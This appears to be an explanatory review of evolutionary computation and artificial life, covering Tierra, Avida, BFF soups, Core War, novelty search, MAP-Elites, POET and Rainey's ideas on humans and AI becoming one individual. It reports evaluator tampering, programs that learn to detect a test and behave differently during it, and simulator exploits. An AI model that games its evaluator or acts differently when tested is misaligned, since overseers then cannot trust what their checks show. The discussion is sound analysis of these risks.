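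If the designer is wrong and people reward the action 5% of the time, a lineage with the prohibition dies the first time they do, after 20 exposures on average. A strong assumption is almost as bad in a deployment of realistic size. With 100 instances, the learner with *β* = 10,000 has a 0.1% chance of surviving 139 exposures, because usually no instance is taking the action when people reward it. The open-minded learner, by contrast, has a 92% chance of surviving the same number.

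Brennan and colleagues conclude that prohibition suits rules the designer is sure of, and that learning suits the rest. That seems right within the model, but the over-cautious lineage again dies out only because selection is all-or-nothing. If agents that wrongly refuse a task keep half their offspring, and agents that break the rule keep none, always refusing is the best policy until people reward the task more than half the time. An agent can then follow a strict rule and still abandon it when the evidence changes. Its first violation in a sandbox also comes much later, after a number of exposures proportional to *N* rather than √*N*. A company that replaces a refusing agent only occasionally is closer to this case than to the original one.

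The agents in the model also can't ask for clarification or hand the decision to a person, which would often be the sensible response to a conflict. The model assumes that rewards are set from outside and observed accurately, so an agent can't tamper with its evaluator to change which action is rewarded. The estimates of how long good conduct lasts therefore don't apply to a search that has found an evaluator exploit, where the agent can break the rule and still collect the reward for keeping it.

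## Experiments with programs that copy themselves: parasites, arms races and symbiosis

The calculations so far assume that rewards come from outside the population. Since about 1990, researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial systems, have studied natural selection among programs that copy themselves. In these experiments, a program's environment consists mostly of other programs, so a trait that helps it may stop helping when those programs change.

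### Tierra

The best-known of these worlds is Tierra, a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Ray seeded its memory with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that only copies itself. The program finds its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of free memory of that size, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and starts the copy as a separate program. The simulator gives each program processor time in turn. When memory fills up, it deletes programs, starting with the oldest, and programs that make errors go sooner. Occasional random changes to the instructions supply the variation.

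Two design choices shaped what followed. Tierra's programs can read and run their neighbours' code but can't overwrite it. Jumps also specify a short pattern instead of a numbered address, and the simulator looks for the nearest match, which may lie inside another program.

A program of 45 instructions soon appeared that had no copying loop. When it reaches the jump to the loop, the simulator finds the matching pattern in a full-length program nearby, and the short program uses that neighbour's loop to copy itself. It is a parasite, since it can't reproduce alone. It has little more than half as many instructions to copy as its host, so it multiplies faster and fills memory that the host's offspring could have used, though it doesn't damage the host directly. As hosts become rare, the parasites have fewer copying loops to use and their numbers fall too.

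Resistant hosts spread next, followed by full-length programs that Ray called hyperparasites. When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's copying loop, the parasite's processor time went to copying the hyperparasite. The hyperparasites drove the parasites out, which left a population of close relatives. In this population, a type evolved that could copy itself only alongside others of its kind. Cheats then evolved that sat between the cooperating programs and captured their processor time. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) likewise lists parasitism and symbiosis among Tierra's results.

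Ray wrote no reward for parasitism, defence or cooperation, but he let programs run each other's code. If each program's memory had been private, the 45-instruction program would have failed to reproduce. His account is closer to natural history than to a controlled experiment. He found interesting types and took their code apart to see how they worked, which is good evidence of what can evolve but much weaker evidence of how often it will.

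### Hosts and parasites in Avida

An arms race might push programs towards greater complexity, or complexity might just drift upwards because the first programs were so simple. Zaman and colleagues tested these two explanations in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014). They used Avida, a later system in which programs copy themselves within private memory and can gain extra processor time by computing logic functions.

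The team added parasites that run inside a host and take some of its processor time. A parasite could infect a host only if they shared at least one logic function, so a host could escape by computing only functions that the parasites did not. Hosts that evolved with parasites came to compute much more complex functions than hosts that evolved alone. The parasite population still carried genes for infecting earlier hosts, so returning to an old, simple function gave little protection.

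The comparison with parasite-free runs makes this firmer evidence than Tierra's, but the result probably depends heavily on the infection rule. The researchers tied resistance to logic functions, so hosts and parasites competed through those functions. Under a different rule, hosts might have escaped by becoming simpler.

### Self-copying programs from random bytes

Tierra and Avida both begin with a replicator that a person wrote. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, began with noise. Their "primordial soup" usually holds 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. The programming language is BFF, an extension of a deliberately minimal language called Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. They move two heads along the program, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, or mark the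 ends of a loop. All other values do nothing. In each round, or epoch, the computer does the following:

1. It pairs programs at random.
2. It joins each pair end to end into one program of 128 bytes.
3. It runs the joined program until it stops or has read 8,192 characters.
4. It cuts the result in half and puts both halves back.

Instructions and data occupy the same bytes, so a running program can overwrite itself or its partner. If the first program in a pair happens to contain a loop that copies it over the second, two copies of the first go back into the soup. One replicator that arose this way had a loop that moved the write head left and the read head right, copying a byte each time. This reversed the byte order, but the program was a palindrome, so the copy was identical to the original.

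Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compressed the whole soup to detect a takeover, because thousands of copies of one program compress very well while random bytes barely compress. They ran each of four set-ups 1,000 times.

| Set-up | Length in epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | about 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random start | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random start plus one hand-written replicator | 128 | 22% |
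| Random start, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | about 16,000 | about 50% |

The short runs show that replicators were rarely present at the start. The seeded runs show that 128 epochs is long enough for a takeover, although a lone replicator usually fails. It is the second program in the pair in half its encounters, and the first may destroy it. The last row shows that mutation is not necessary. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

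Whether replicators arise depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within about 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest replicator the team could write was 60 bytes long, and no replicators arose. None arose in a variant with a 25-byte replicator either, even after billions of executions. The chance of any particular 25-byte string appearing at random is about 1 in 10^60, although many different strings may work. Replicators that the researchers planted in these soups often took over quickly, so they can persist in SUBLEQ even though they seem unable to arise there spontaneously.

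The soups also produced traits that can look pointless to a researcher who sees only the code. In another Forth experiment, all the code sat on one long tape and execution began at random positions. The replicators tended to have a long stretch of code that did nothing, followed by a short working part. Starting in the middle of the working part usually caused an error. The padding made this less likely, though it also slowed copying.

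### Does the soup search better than chance?

A takeover shows that a replicator has spread, but not when the first one appeared. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) separated the two events in *BFF* with a direct test. They ran a program next to random noise, ran the resulting copy next to fresh noise, and continued for five steps in several parallel branches. A program counted as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably survived.

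They then compared the soup with methods in which programs never interact. Some methods sampled a new program each time, and others randomly changed a small share of bytes at each step. The table gives the average number of programs tested for each replicator found.

| Method | All byte values equally likely | Byte mix taken from the soup | Half instructions or the number 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random programs | 29 million | 1.7 million | 94,000 |
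| Random changes to 1% of bytes per step | 440 million | 19 million | 990,000 |

The soup needed about 5 million. By these counts, fresh programs with the best mix found replicators about 53 times faster, though Knierim and colleagues put the factor at 25. The number 64 helps because it can place the two heads exactly one program length apart. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between BFF programs is not an unusually powerful way to search. This partly revises an earlier argument by Agüera y Arcas, who is an author of both papers.

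The revision may go slightly too far, because the best mix builds in knowledge of which bytes are useful, and the soup started without that knowledge. When all byte values are equally likely, the soup is about 6 times faster than drawing fresh programs and 88 times faster than random changes at 1% per step, which is near the soup's own early rate of change. Even with the soup's own byte mix, random changes at that rate are nearly four times slower than the soup. Interaction seems to help, perhaps largely by filling the soup with instructions, but someone who already knows the language can do better by choosing random bytes with unequal probabilities.

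### Merger or copying?

Symbiogenesis, the origin of a new kind of individual through the merger of formerly separate ones, has a long history in computing. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares the BFF soup with the work of Nils Aall Barricelli, whose "symbioorganisms" were self-replicating structures that emerged from populations of simple interacting elements. One difference is that Barricelli studied the rules of interaction themselves, whereas the BFF interpreter is fixed.

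Agüera y Arcas argues in Antikythera's *Origins*, a book chapter, that symbiogenesis drives innovation in the soup more than mutation does. Long before any program copies itself in full, short fragments of code copy other fragments, often imperfectly and to odd locations. Fragments that produce more code together than separately become common, and in his view the first full replicator is a combination of such fragments. Complex programs also emerge without any mutation, so their complexity must come from rearranging existing code.

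To support this, he traced every byte in a run back to its origin. A full replicator appeared just before 6 million interactions, and its parts were modified copies of one shorter, imperfect replicator. This shows copying and recombination, but a program assembled from altered copies of a single ancestor is more like a duplicated gene than a union of two independent organisms.

Knierim and colleagues tested the idea more directly and found that the first replicator doesn't need a series of mergers. They defined a merger as the copying of adjacent bytes that no earlier step had copied together, and they cancelled any interaction whose merger was too deeply nested or combined too many sources. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits that allowed copying. Even when they forbade all copying, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting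 one, 40% of runs eventually produced a replicator.

Blocking mergers stopped replicators from taking over the soup, but this may not show that symbiosis matters later on. The definition of a merger is broad enough that it seems to include a replicator that picks up one changed byte and then copies itself, so the block may have stopped ordinary inheritance of new variants.

*Origins* describes smaller replicators that live inside larger ones after a takeover. Some destroy the host's copying code, some have no effect, and some make spare copies of the host's code that protect it against mutation. Agüera y Arcas expects the helpful ones to prevail because they last longest. He is probably right about the direction, because code on the same tape gets copied together, so a fragment that ruins its host usually ruins its own chance of being copied. In Tierra, harming one host does little to reduce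 a parasite's chance of being copied, because its offspring can use whichever host is nearby. The evidence is therefore strong that code is copied and rearranged, but much weaker that separate lineages merge into a new individual.

### A soup with a task

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added a task while still requiring programs to copy themselves. Their soup has about 524,000 random programs of 32 bytes, written for an emulated Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. They divided it into 32 regions and gave each region a polynomial to calculate. A program that answers correctly on three inputs is always eligible to interact in that round, while one that fails has a 30% chance of being eligible. The system never copies programs itself, so copies of a program that can replicate eventually overwrite one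 that solves its task but can't.

The first replicators to spread used a chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes. The number of solved tasks fell as these replicators overwrote programs that could do the calculations. Later replicators used a single block-copy instruction that needed only a few bytes. This left room for other code, and the number of solved tasks rose again. The compact replicators also survived mutations better, so they took over even without tasks, though more slowly. When the team removed the block-copy instruction, another compact mechanism replaced it, but only the runs with tasks completed this change within ten million epochs.

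In a further experiment, the team made programs less likely to interact the more steps they took during the test. The programs evolved to distinguish the test from ordinary interactions and to run less code during it, much as some Avida organisms had behaved differently under test. The team did not reward test detection directly. A program runs alone during the test, so its copying code presumably only adds steps there, and a program that detects the test can avoid running that code. This is fairly harmless because the programs still had to give the right answers to benefit, but the same mechanism could hide something that the test was meant to catch.

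### Digital Red Queen

In biology, the Red Queen effect is the need to keep adapting just to hold one's place. It is named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and the last one running wins. A warrior can scatter instructions that crash any opponent that executes them, copy itself around the memory, or scan for enemies before attacking.

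The experiment starts with one warrior. In the first round, evolutionary search finds a second warrior that beats it. Each later round searches for a warrior that does well against all the earlier winners together. The mutation operator is a language model, which receives a short manual for the game, an existing warrior and an instruction to change the warrior in ways that might improve it. Within a round, an archive keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type, defined by how many processes a warrior starts and how much memory it covers.

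Kumar and colleagues tested the evolved warriors against 294 warriors written by people. Warriors from separate one-round searches collectively beat or drew with 283 of them, about 96%, but any single one beat only about 28%, because each specialised in defeating the opponent it had evolved against. With more rounds, individual warriors became effective against a wider range of opponents. Warriors from independent runs also came to behave more alike, which Kumar and colleagues compare to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

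This is artificial selection, since every round has a written fitness function. The arms race is rather one-sided because earlier winners never change, so they can't evolve a response as Tierra's hosts did. Each new opponent also counts for less. By round 20, the latest winner is only one of 20 opponents, so adding it changes the fitness function less than earlier additions did. Some of the convergence may also come from the language model's biases instead of from selection, since the model writes the changes in every run. The experiment does show quite clearly that a candidate can perform very well against a fixed opponent and still be brittle, and that a growing set of opponents is a partial remedy.

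### Genesis

By contrast, *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) describes an attempt to remove the score from a system that began with one. It reports 12 runs of 10,000 generations with a population of 512. A companion paper, *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026), describes the set-up in more detail. Agents live on a 128 × 128 grid where two simulated chemicals react and spread. Each agent senses the chemicals around it and its own energy, then moves, secretes or stays idle. The runs began with a score for gathering energy, and the score's weight fell to zero over 2,000 generations.

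Evolution counted as sustained if at least 10% of changes to the genome typically lasted more than 500 generations. Seven of the 12 runs met this standard, significantly more than under four comparison methods. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 81%. Behaviour stopped becoming more complex at about the same level in every successful run, so Sharma does not claim open-ended evolution.

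The next experiment tested whether complexity would keep growing if agents could change their environment by leaving a lasting chemical in it. Agents could release the chemical in ten runs, while in ten sham runs they spent the same energy but no chemical appeared. After 50,000 generations per run, complexity had not grown in either group, and the agents' behaviour was equally complex in both. This is the best-designed part of the project, because the sham runs separate the effect of the chemical from the effect of spending energy on it. Later versions with a more flexible genome do show growing complexity, but that evidence comes from four random seeds in one set of tests and a single seed in another.

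The claim that Genesis has no fitness function is doubtful. The computer rejects genomes that use too much energy, and it chooses survivors by comparing energy efficiency, resource gathering and stability of interactions. One agent beats another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. An archive brings back old types when novelty runs low, and a regulator adjusts the constraints to keep between 70% and 90% of the population viable. Removing either the archive or the regulator made over 90% of runs fail. Sharma describes these criteria as constraints, not objectives, but a person still chose what counts as better. Genesis arguably replaces one criterion with several, whereas in the BFF soup the computer never compares two programs.

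### Mitochondria and the major transitions

The soup experiments borrow the idea of symbiogenesis from biology. The standard example is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that releases energy from food. *Origins* recounts that roughly two billion years ago, a bacterium came to live inside another single-celled organism, and its descendants became mitochondria. They have since lost most of their genes and can no longer live alone. The biologist Lynn Margulis championed this account from the 1960s.

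Biologists count this among the major evolutionary transitions, in which things that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger whole that reproduces as one. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into multicellular organisms, and insects into colonies. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) distinguishes transitions that unite relatives, as when the offspring of one cell stay together, from those that unite unrelated partners, such as mitochondria and their host cells. Relatives already share their heredity but need a way to reproduce as a group, while unrelated partners have to acquire a shared heredity.

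An outside structure can supply that heredity at first. Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding and illustrates it with two strains of bacteria that differ only in whether they glow red or green. Researchers mixed the strains in 60 small wells and defined a fit community as an even mix, which looks yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 yellowest communities and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start new ones. After 35 rounds the communities were still yellow. When they instead picked the 30 communities at random, green cells took over every well because they grow faster.

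Here selection on whole communities overcame selection on cells. The plastic wells kept communities apart and the researchers reproduced them, so the bacteria had done nothing to become a unit. Rainey expects that continued selection would favour cells that maintain an even mixture on their own, for example by sticking together, until the community no longer needed this external scaffold. Mathematical models support this, but the experiment he reports shows only that the mixture lasts while the scaffold is in place.

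### Could humans and AI become one individual?

Rainey applies the same reasoning to people and their AI devices. People vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Devices don't reproduce, but if the contents of a parent's device, shaped by years of use, were copied to the child's device, the pair of person and device would have offspring that resembled it. If the pairs also differed in how many children they had, natural selection would act on them. A law or a strong custom could provide the scaffold. Rainey thinks inheritance from one parent would work best, by analogy with mitochondria, which would compete within the child if they came from both parents.

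This joint inheritance is the crucial condition. Dependence on a technology is not enough, however deep it goes. In Rainey (2026), *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, three routes are set apart by whether they meet it:

- Central AI systems persist, learn from their users and change which people do well, but do not reproduce. Rainey says that today's large language models broadly fit this description, and he places such systems largely outside full evolutionary individuality.
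- AI systems that reproduce and evolve by themselves form partnerships with people, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with their hosts.
- Children inherit AI from their parents as part of their upbringing.

The new term "autogenic" refers to transitions that begin with something a lineage has produced itself. Transmissible cancer is a biological precedent for the first step, in which a lineage produces a new evolving population from within. Tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish began as one animal's own cells and now pass between animals as independent lineages. Tierra's 45-instruction parasite similarly descended from the programs it exploited. The tumours and the Tierra parasite both stayed parasitic, so they are not precedents for the merger.

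Rainey and Michael Hochberg made a related case in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they imagine people providing reproduction and energy while AI serves as the informational hub. Rainey compares this to the division of labour inside a cell, where the nucleus has most of the control and the mitochondria supply the power. Selection generally doesn't depend on which partner came first, so people could end up in the mitochondrion's place. Hochberg doesn't consider such a change necessarily threatening, and points out that many earlier transitions also involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable organisation.

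Rainey calls the analysis speculative. He answers at length the objection that AI is just another tool, since a hammer also affects its owner's prospects and passes from parent to child. He replies that AI learns and responds in real time, so people and AI can adapt to each other quickly. That difference is real, but it also weakens the inheritance that the argument needs, because an assistant that keeps learning from the child will become less like the parents' assistant.

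Updates weaken it further. If each year's new version of an assistant keeps 80% of what a family's use had shaped, about 0.4% is left after 25 years. Most people also use a small number of shared models, so much of what could differ between pairs is the same for everyone, which leaves little variation for selection to act on. A law could in principle stop updates to each family's assistant and require parents to pass it on, but people would have good reasons to want the newer version.

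Rainey describes the transition as "imminently realizable", but although the scaffold could appear quickly, selection on human families would also have to act, and that would be slow. The bacterial experiment took 70 days to complete 35 rounds, while 35 human generations of 25 years would take 875 years. In addition, the researchers eliminated half of the communities in every round, which is far harsher than any plausible effect of an AI assistant on family size.

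Companies avoid some of these difficulties. Rainey suggests that if a business stored its routines, training methods and decisions in a portable AI system, others could copy the system to start similar businesses. Market competition could then favour whichever combinations of business and AI spread best, and employees might keep their jobs to the extent that they followed the system's routines. The copies could be nearly exact, and a generation might last months. But each new business would hire new people, so the human part would not be inherited. Such businesses would look more like an evolving AI system that recruits people as needed than a merger of two lineages. Whether AI that evolves by itself would stay under human control is a separate dispute.

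## Searching for a target or searching for novelty

Unlike the builders of digital soups, most people who run an evolutionary search want a particular result, and they score candidates by how close they come to it. This can fail even if the score is accurate and the evaluator has no bugs, because the route to a good design may pass through designs that score badly. Researchers call a fitness function deceptive when it steers the search away from the result it is meant to reward. Since about 2008 they have tried to avoid this by rewarding something else, such as novelty, but selection still favours whatever scores well on the new measure, whether or not it is what they intended.

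### A maze with misleading dead ends

The best-known demonstration is by Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot has six sensors for the distance to the nearest walls and four that indicate the rough direction of the goal. It gets 400 time steps and succeeds if it finishes within five units of the goal. The fitness function is

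*f* = 300 − *d*

where *d* is the distance from the robot's final position to the goal. This is a straight-line distance that ignores walls, so a robot stuck in a dead end just across a wall from the goal scores very well. In the harder of two mazes, the real route first leads away from the goal. A robot that has made a start on it scores worse than the one in the dead end, and selection tends to remove it.

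Novelty search ignores the goal and scores each candidate by how far its behaviour is from the behaviours most like it:

*ρ*(*x*) = (dist(*x*, *μ*_1) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*_k)) / *k*

Here *μ*_1 to *μ*_k are the *k* nearest neighbours of *x* among the current population and an archive of earlier candidates that were novel when they appeared. Lehman and Stanley used *k* = 15 and defined a robot's behaviour as the place where it finishes. With *k* = 3, a robot that finishes 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores 2, and one that finishes 20, 25 and 30 units away scores 25, wherever the goal is. As more robots finish in a dead end, the novelty score for finishing there falls, while the distance score stays the same.

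Both searches used NEAT, an algorithm that starts from small neural networks and evolves both their wiring and their weights. In a third version, Lehman and Stanley gave candidates random scores. They ran each version 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

| Score used for selection | Medium maze, runs solved | Average evaluations, medium maze | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
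| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| Random | 21 | – | 4 |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress towards the goal was no better than rewarding candidates at random. The difference between 39 successes and 3 is far too large to be luck. But Lehman and Stanley designed the maze to be deceptive, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary problems are deceptive. Novelty search also has limits on mazes of this kind. In a retest by *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it succeeded 48 times on the hard maze but only 39 and 24 times on two harder ones.

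Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, then compared the two kinds of search on a simulated two-legged robot that has 15 seconds to travel as far as it can. Early controllers all fall over, so a distance score favours whichever one falls the farthest. A controller that begins to swing its legs rhythmically may fall sooner and score lower, even though it is closer to walking. Novelty search rewards it for falling in a new way. Over 50 runs, robots evolved for novelty travelled 4.04 metres on average, and those evolved for distance travelled 2.88 metres. The best robot evolved for novelty travelled 13.7 metres, and the best evolved for distance travelled 6.8 metres.

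Selection also affected network size, which neither score included. The walking networks evolved for distance had 273 connections on average, and those evolved for novelty had 88. The gap was similar in the medium maze, 67 against 25, although the longer search may explain some of it, since NEAT adds connections as it runs. Lehman and Stanley suggest that a deceptive score keeps the search from finding compact solutions. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

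### Difference that is worth nothing

The success of novelty search depended on the maze's outer walls. Lehman and Stanley removed two of them so that robots could wander into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 runs out of 100, and search guided by the distance score solved it in 2. Outside the maze, a robot can earn a high novelty score by heading in a slightly different direction from its predecessors, which requires no skill at avoiding walls. There is always more empty space, so the archive can't stop this strategy from earning high scores.

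Novelty search can still work when its behaviour measure has many dimensions. Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position in the enclosed maze 200 times per run, which makes each behaviour a list of 400 numbers, and performance hardly changed. With a much coarser measure, which divided the maze into 16 squares and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical, the search took about three times as long. Describing each robot only by its distance from the goal was much worse, and novelty search solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs. That measure treats a robot in a dead end and a robot on the right route as the same if they are equally far from the goal.

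So the number of dimensions matters less than whether a robot has to learn something useful to be different. In the enclosed maze it does, because the places no robot has reached are the ones that are hard to reach. Many engineering problems lack this constraint, since a program can crash in any number of new ways, and a simulator bug that flings a robot across the map would earn a huge novelty score. Lehman and Stanley also point out that novelty search doesn't reward improving a solution once it has found one, and they suggest refining its best results with an ordinary search.

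*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) acknowledges that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. To address this, it combines novelty and an objective with the choices of a person watching the search.

### Keeping the best of each kind

MAP-Elites combines difference and quality automatically. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it as a search for the best candidate of every kind, where the user decides what counts as a kind. For robots, the user might choose height and weight as features and speed as the measure of performance. The algorithm divides the range of each feature into steps, which gives a grid of cells, and then works as follows:

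1. It creates some random candidates, measures the features and performance of each, and keeps the best one in each cell.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the candidate there.
3. It measures the copy and finds the cell where it belongs, which need not be its parent's cell.
4. It stores the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the occupant, and returns to step 2.

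A fast, light robot never competes with a slow, heavy one, so the fastest design can't simply take over the whole population.

Mouret and Clune's main test used small neural networks that take eight pixels as input and must detect whether there is an object on both the left and the right. The features were a network's total connection cost and how far it divides into separate modules. Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, a version of novelty search that adds local competition, and random sampling, running each 20 times with the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better networks, as it is designed to do. It also found the best single network, which is more telling because that was the ordinary algorithm's only goal.

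That advantage didn't clearly carry over to a second problem, designing soft robots made of small cubes. MAP-Elites found a much wider range of robots, but its fastest robot was not significantly faster than the other methods' fastest. Only 5 to 8 runs per method had finished when Mouret and Clune published, and they asked readers not to draw firm conclusions yet.

Some of the soft robots, upright sheets one cube thick, scored unexpectedly well by exploiting a quirk in the simulator. They formed a thin, easily visible strip of high scores on the map, and Mouret and Clune estimate that ordinary searches might need hundreds or thousands of runs to reveal it. The grid also confined the sheets to the cells for very thin robots. But an exploit that worked at any height and weight would not be confined this way, and MAP-Elites would keep the best robot using it in each cell.

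The grid protects variety only in the features that the user chose. Mouret and Clune traced four networks from different parts of one grid back to the same random network in the first generation. Four is a small sample, but this suggests that one lineage can spread across much of a grid and carry its unmeasured traits into cells that look different. Mouret and Clune also note that a fixed grid can't be open-ended, because it has no cells for kinds of candidate that the user didn't foresee.

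This work is older, but newer systems still draw parents from a varied archive. The Core War experiments kept one warrior per behavioural type. AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve algorithms, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses them to improve coding agents, also keep archives.

Researchers still disagree about whether a search needs to protect variety explicitly. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) returns to the maze and replaces the single score with a separate score for each region. Lexicase selection then chooses each parent by going through these scores in random order and keeping only the candidates that do best on each. The robot that does best in one region becomes a parent whenever that region comes up first. With 16 or 64 regions, this method did better than MAP-Elites. The result is a good argument that a search doesn't need a special reward for novelty. But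 dividing the score by region builds in the assumption that location matters, much as the behaviour measure does in novelty search.

### Tests that evolve too

The evaluator can also change during the run. In 1990, Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if they are in the wrong order. Fully checking a network that sorts 16 numbers takes 65,536 tests, one for each possible sequence of 16 zeros and ones. With a small fixed sample of tests, selection favours networks that sort the sample, even if they fail on other inputs. Hillis therefore let the tests evolve as well and rewarded them for exposing networks that failed. Once most networks can pass a test, it receives little reward, and harder tests replace it.

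*Abandoning Objectives* lists Hillis's work among several impressive successes of coevolution, in which a candidate's score depends on other evolving candidates. It also lists three common failures. Both sides may settle into mediocrity. They may cycle, each relearning answers to tricks that the other had dropped. Or one side may get so far ahead that every contest has the same result, so the scores no longer distinguish better candidates from worse ones.

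A correct sorting network can sort any list, so no test is impossible. Most problems lack this guarantee. If the tests were obstacle courses for robots, rewarding courses for stopping the robots would soon produce courses that no robot could finish.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, dealt with this by accepting only courses of middling difficulty. POET evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, and each course has its own neural network to control the walker. The walker earns points mainly for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points. The search begins with flat ground and repeats three operations:

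- It mutates courses on which the walker already scores at least 200, for instance by widening the gaps or raising the stumps. It keeps a new course only if the current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, and it gives priority to unusual courses.
- It improves every network on its own course with an evolution strategy, which tries 512 slightly altered copies and moves the weights towards those that did well.
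- It regularly tries each network on the other courses, and replaces the resident network wherever a visitor does better.

The population holds 20 courses, and the oldest make way for new ones.

For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new networks on them from scratch with the same evolution strategy. The best of five attempts on each course scored between 13.6 and 39.6. These walkers had learned to move forward until they met an obstacle and then stop. One lowered a foot into a wide gap, found its balance and stayed there until time ran out. The penalty for falling was meant to teach the walkers to stay upright, and standing still was the easiest way to avoid it.

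Another baseline trained the walker on courses that grew gradually harder until they matched one of POET's. It often succeeded on the easiest targets but not on the harder ones. POET also did much worse without transfers between courses, and in three such runs it solved none of the courses in the hardest class.

One example shows why transfers help. On flat ground, a walker had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. POET moved a copy of it to a course with small stumps, where it kept tripping and eventually learned to stand and jump. POET then returned this upright walker to the flat course. After further training it scored 349, while the original, which had stayed on flat ground, reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

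The comparison favours POET because every target was a course that POET had already solved. Wang and colleagues concede that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The gentler baseline had as many training steps as POET used along the line of courses that led to the target. This count excludes much of the training on POET's other branches, even though those branches could have supplied useful transfers.

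The difficulty filter can also let through impossible courses. A course with an impossible gap halfway along might well score between 50 and 300, since a walker can earn points on the way to the gap and then freeze. Such a course can't produce offspring until its walker reaches 200 points, which limits the damage, but it would still occupy one of the 20 places for a while. Courses are also limited to stumps, gaps, steps and rough ground, each with a maximum size. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, acknowledges that the original demonstration struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

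### Copying better models

Population-based training moves networks between copies of the same problem, rather than between different problems as POET does. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg et al., 2017) introduced the method. In gradient training, an engineer usually chooses settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. Population-based training starts many networks with different settings and trains them in parallel, without needing a central process to coordinate them. After a minimum number of steps, or once it reaches some level of performance, a network may copy the weights and settings of a better one (the exploit stage). It then changes the copied settings slightly at random, or draws new ones (the explore stage), and returns to gradient training.

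The method adds selection to gradient training, so when a better network's weights are copied, behaviour that the score doesn't measure is copied with them. In the simplest version, each network copies the current leader, so one set of weights can spread through the whole population once every member has had a turn to copy. Perturbing the settings afterwards does little to restore variety in the weights.

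Deception can also arise from timing. Reducing the learning rate often brings a quick improvement, while a higher rate might lead to a better network much later. Comparing scores too early therefore favours the lower rate. The score may also come from a validation set, which is data held back from training to check the result. If that score repeatedly determines which networks are copied, the validation set becomes part of the fitness function and no longer provides an independent check. A fair trial therefore needs fresh data at the end. It also needs a baseline of equally many networks trained separately with random settings, which is the counterpart of independent sampling.

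### Asking a language model what is interesting

All these methods still need a person to define what counts as different, whether that is a final position, a pair of features or a list of obstacles. *OMNI* (2023) tries to use a language model for this judgment. It argues that a learning system with endless possible tasks should practise those that are both learnable and interesting, and that no one has managed to define "interesting" with a formula. Models trained on large amounts of human writing may have learned a usable sense of what is interesting. Such a model could reject the robot that wanders off in a new direction outside the maze, which the novelty formula can't do.

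*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the idea to tasks that a model invents and writes as code. The model can't read the whole archive of earlier tasks, so it is given a small batch of related ones and proposes a new one. A model then judges whether the proposal is interestingly different from the most similar tasks in the archive. The rationale for this check is that models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. *OMNI-EPIC* compares the process to science, where researchers build on a few earlier papers and then search the literature to see whether their idea is new.

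The measure is now a model's opinion, and selection can exploit that too. A task may read as original but require the same skill as one already in the archive. Occasional mistakes also matter when interesting proposals are rare. If one proposal in 100 is interesting, and the judge accepts 90% of the interesting ones and 5% of the dull ones, only about 15% of the accepted tasks are interesting. The dull ones enter the archive and serve as examples for later proposals, so they can lead to more dull tasks. A judge that learned its taste from existing human work may also reject something that has no precedent.

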